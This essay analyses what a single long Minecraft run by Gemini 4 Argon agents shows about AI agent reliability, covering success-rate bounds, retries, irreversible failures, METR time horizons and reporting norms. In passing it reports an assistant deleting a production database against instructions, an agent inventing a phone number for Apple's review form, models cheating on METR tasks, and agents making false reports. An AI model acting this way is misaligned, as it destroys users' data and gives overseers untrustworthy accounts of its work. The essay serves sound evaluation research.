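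Selection can also happen when researchers choose what to publish. Suppose ten research groups each launched one team with a 10% chance of winning. There is a 65% chance that at least one group would win. That group could truthfully report a win on its first launch, and the groups that failed might publish nothing. It is unknown how many groups have tried to beat Minecraft with language models and given up.

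### How many wins it would take

Let p be the probability that the team wins in a new random world under the same conditions. If the runs are independent, the chance of winning all of n runs is p multiplied by itself n times. By the usual convention, a value of p is too low to be believable if it would produce such a perfect record less than 5% of the time. The lowest value that remains is the one-sided 95% lower bound:

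lower bound = 0.05^(1/n)

The table applies this formula and gives the token cost at Google's standard price, which is double the introductory one.

| Wins without a loss | Lower bound on success rate | Token cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | $1,040 |
| 10 | 74% | $10,400 |
| 29 | 90% | About $30,000 |
| 59 | 95% | About $61,000 |

One successful run can't rule out a low success rate, such as 5%, although rates of 50% or 90% fit the result much better.

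Even a team that wins 90% of its runs on average would win 29 in a row less than 5% of the time. If the team lost once, the researchers would need 46 runs in total, costing about $48,000, to support the same lower bound of 90% on its win rate.

These sums are large compared with the cost of testing agents on short tasks. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) carried out 21,730 agent runs for about $40,000, or less than $2 each. The same money would pay for 38 Minecraft runs. *Transect* (2026), a paper on monitoring long agent evaluations, gives cost as a reason evaluators rarely repeat them. But $61,000 is a modest expense for a company that develops frontier models, and the company could run the games in parallel.

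The researchers would also have to set a limit on time or money. The agents had no deadline, and a team with unlimited time could win almost every time. With a limit of 54 hours, twice as long as the original run, a failed run would cost about $2,080. If half the runs won at $1,040 each and the other half reached the limit, each win would cost $3,120 on average.

### Why retries matter

The thirteen steps from bare hands to the Ender Dragon can show how much an agent gains from being able to try again. Suppose it succeeds at each step with probability s and may try each step up to r times. Its chance of completing all thirteen is

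(1 − (1 − s)^r)^13.

| Tries allowed per step | Agent with a 90% chance per try | Agent with a 50% chance per try |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 88% | 2% |
| 3 | 99% | 18% |
| 5 | Over 99.9% | 66% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 99% |

With one try per step, the better agent finishes a quarter of the time and the weaker one almost never does. With ten tries, both nearly always finish, and they would differ only in the time and tokens they use. The Minecraft agents could retry without limit, so their win is poor evidence of how often they succeed on the first attempt.

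The calculation assumes that every try has the same chance of success, that tries are independent, and that a failure leaves the agent no worse off. But an agent that misunderstands a problem can fail the same way every time. The team spent about seven and a half hours in the End before it targeted the crystals, and more attempts with the old plan would probably have achieved little. If an agent has a 10% chance of never understanding a necessary step, unlimited retries cannot raise its chance of finishing above 90%.

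### When a failure is final

Almost every failure in the run was reversible. To see how much the win depended on this, suppose that each of the 605 deaths had a small probability q of making the task impossible to complete. The chance of getting through all of them is

(1 − q)^605.

If each death has a 0.1% chance of causing an irreversible failure, the team gets through the task without one 55% of the time. If the chance is 1%, that falls to about 0.2%. For the team to have a 90% chance, only about one death in 5,700 could cause an irreversible failure.

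This model treats all deaths as equally dangerous and independent, which they would not be. If half of all runs carried no risk and the other half carried a 0.2% risk per death, the average risk would still be 0.1%, but 65% of the runs would survive instead of 55%.

The agents might also take fewer risks if a death could end the task. Cutting deaths from 605 to 61 would raise the chance of surviving at q = 1% from 0.2% to 54%. GPT-6 Astra's NetHack win shows that an agent can be careful enough to complete a long game with permanent death.

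Agents at work can also make mistakes that are hard to undo. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2025 case in which an AI assistant from the coding company Replit deleted a production database, despite instructions not to. Such a database holds the live data that a business depends on, and it can be restored only from a usable backup. Google DeepMind's server saved the Minecraft world every five minutes, but a company's agent may work on systems that nobody has backed up.

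Severe failures can make an agent unsafe to use even when they are rare. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, describes most agent failures as benign and some as catastrophic. Neither an average over all failures nor a total such as 605 deaths shows which failures were catastrophic.

### Whether software and office work require the same skills

Faldor and colleagues write that complex software engineering and enterprise tasks require the same long-horizon coding and coordination between agents. The run supports part of this claim. The agents pursued one goal for more than a day while repeatedly condensing their histories, as agents on a large software project also have to do. They found faults in their own code, shared the fixes and divided the work without a human manager. The developers had built the coding agent for general use, so these abilities did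 not come from software written for Minecraft.

Other long runs support the same conclusion. Kapoor and colleagues surveyed ten of them, including one in which agents built a C compiler for about $20,000. They found that agents stay coherent for a long time on coding tasks when they have good supporting software, but are much weaker at operating programs by looking at the screen.

But Minecraft differs from most work in ways that made the agents' task easier:

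- Retries cost little. A player returns after dying, while an email to a customer or a payment to the wrong account has effects outside the agent's control.
- Mineflayer gave the agents the exact state of the world around them. In an office, an agent may have to rely on outdated documents or ask people who disagree.
- Players have documented Minecraft thoroughly, and Gemini 4 Argon had learned much of this in training. It is unlikely to know a company's internal software equally well.
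- The game announces a win. Many projects have no equivalent signal that the work is finished and good enough.

Current models seem to have particular trouble where there is no such signal. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above its predecessor Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

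Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on work tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard the group sets for its employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

Apple's approval of the iPhone app was a misleading sign of success. Approval meant that Kapoor and colleagues' agent had met its goal, but the app's sound switch did nothing, and the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's review form. Killing a dragon in Minecraft is a clearer sign of success because the dragon is either dead or alive.

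The app's costs also differed from those of the Minecraft run. Building and submitting it cost $25 in tokens, while checking for Apple's decision over ten days cost about $975. An estimate of the price of office work based on the Minecraft bill could easily miss the cost of waiting for other people.

### What repeated tests have found

Rabanser and colleagues measured reliability, which a single run cannot show. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as searching the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and the researchers used the 26 tasks that an earlier check had found free of errors.

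Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways, changed the format of tools and data, and made tools fail 20% of the time. They calculated twelve metrics for consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Predictability means whether an agent can indicate when it is likely to be wrong. Safety depends on how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm results.

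Their score for consistent outcomes on one task is

(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of attempts that succeed. Five successes out of five score 1, and so do five failures, because the agent behaves the same way each time. Four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04. A task attempted only once always scores 1, whether the agent wins or loses, so the formula is useless for the Minecraft run until someone repeats it.

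Across models released over 24 months, overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains in customer service and hardly any on GAIA. Agents often failed at tasks they had solved in another attempt. Most handled broken tools well, but some did worse when the researchers merely reworded the instructions. Token use also varied widely between attempts, especially on GAIA, so a second Minecraft run could cost much more or less than $1,040 even if the team won again.

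The server restarted six times during the Minecraft run, and the team carried on after each interruption. This small test fits the finding that agents handle technical failures well, but it doesn't show how they would respond to different instructions.

These results may not fully apply to Gemini 4 Argon, because the most recent Google model in the study was Gemini 3.5 Flash and the tasks were far shorter than a dragon hunt. However, *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven frontier models on 36 long research and development tasks and also found that performance varied substantially from run to run.

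How consistent an agent must be depends on who checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures can be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works alone. A programmer can reject an assistant's bad suggestion before it takes effect. Nobody approved the Minecraft agents' programs before they ran, so a company using agents this way would need to hold them to the stricter standard.

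### What time horizons measure

The 27 hours are the length of the run, which is easy to confuse with a time horizon, METR's best-known measure of AI progress. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent has a given chance of success. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours, however long the agent takes.

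By that definition, the dragon hunt is probably much shorter than 27 hours. METR pays skilled people to finish its tasks as quickly as they can. The most comparable human times for Minecraft are those of the cooperative speedrunning pair, who needed about 2.5 player-hours for each of their first two finished runs. This is only a rough guide, since the two may have known the game better than METR's experts know their tasks.

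The horizon shrinks quickly when the required success rate rises. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula

horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β),

where h is the 50% horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For OpenAI's GPT-5, METR's figures in August 2025 were 2 hours and 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, as quoted by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. These two values imply a β of about 0.8. Putting that into the formula gives a horizon of less than four minutes at 95% success and about half a minute at 99%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

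Newer models have much longer horizons, but METR can't measure them as precisely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours). Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In June 2026, METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11 hours if runs in which the model cheated counted as failures, and at more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered neither figure robust, and in November it added longer and more open-ended tasks.

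The horizons are also uncertain because they depend on how long the tasks take humans. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but would hardly change the rate of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases in task length.

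Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses other benchmark scores to estimate a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for the best models on 1 September. That is 133 times the figure for work inside OpenAI and 177 times the figure for work inside Google, which comes from the documentation for Gemini 4 Argon. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

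Part of this gap comes from comparing different models. When Naam compares figures for the same model, his estimate is still 41 times Google's. Some internal tasks may also have been impossible for any agent, which would make the companies' figures too low. Even so, a nine-minute horizon is compatible with the Minecraft win. An agent can fail one in five short tasks and still finish a game that lasts more than a day if it can notice its failures and try again.

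METR normally runs each task six times, which also gives some idea of how well one success predicts another. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the same proportions applied to Minecraft worlds, and mixed results meant a 50% chance, one win in a world would raise the estimated chance of winning there again from 50% to 83%. It would be weaker evidence about other worlds, which might belong to the third where the team always fails.

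### Norms for judging a single long run

Expensive tasks will often be run only once, so Kapoor and colleagues propose six norms for reporting such runs. They write that a single success can show that a task is feasible but reveal little about a typical attempt. The table applies their norms to the Minecraft run.

| Norm | How the Minecraft run compares |
|---|---|
| State what the run measures | Clear in the list of limits, broader in the claim about enterprise work |
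| Document human interventions | No human input reported, but no causes given for the six restarts |
| Analyze and release the logs | Complete records and a manual review of a sample, but only excerpts and totals in the paper |
| Monitor the agents live | Observer and dashboard |
| Do dry runs first | None reported |
| Report the cost | Token counts and list-price estimates for the run and the whole session |

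The paper by Faldor and colleagues is more informative than Google's account of an earlier demonstration, in which agents on Gemini 3.5 Flash built an operating system for $916.92. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues criticized that account in an essay because Google advertised a single prompt that turned out to be thousands of lines long. Google also didn't disclose how many attempts the result took, or release the prompt, code or logs. Faldor and colleagues state that their run was the first launch, and they print most of its one-paragraph objective.

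Releasing the Minecraft logs would be the easiest improvement, since the files already exist. Outsiders could then check the developer's account of the deaths, the false reports and the long delay before the crystals. They still couldn't calculate a success rate from one run. Kapoor and colleagues suggest reporting that rate for a given budget.

### Changes that would test robustness

Repeating the run under the same conditions would measure reliability, and changing one condition at a time would test robustness. These changes would be the most informative:

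- **New seeds.** Other random worlds would show how much the team's lucky start helped. *ASIWorld* (2026), a benchmark in which agents play a survival game for seven hours, also calls for repeated runs with several seeds, because agents divide their time differently in each run.
- **Normal and Hard difficulty.** A sharp fall in the number of wins on these harsher settings would mean that the agents had relied on surviving their mistakes.
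- **One life per player.** At the original death rate, all four players would typically be dead after about 22 minutes, before the team had even made flint and steel. Researchers should test this on Easy first, since Minecraft's Hardcore mode also sets the difficulty to Hard.
- **Pixels in place of code.** The agents would have to recognize monsters and ledges on a screen and respond with a keyboard and mouse. This would test how much they depended on Mineflayer's exact information, although images would also change the token bill.
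- **Another model.** Keeping the instructions, tools and worlds the same would separate what Gemini 4 Argon contributed from what the surrounding software did.

Ten runs each on Easy, Normal and Hard, plus ten with one life per player, would cost about $41,600 at the standard price if each run used as many tokens as the original. Ten runs per setting would be enough to detect large effects. If the team won all ten games on Easy and five on Hard, chance alone would put all five losses on Hard less than 2% of the time. If it won seven on Hard, chance alone would put all three losses there about 10% of the time, so the researchers would need more runs to tell whether difficulty mattered.
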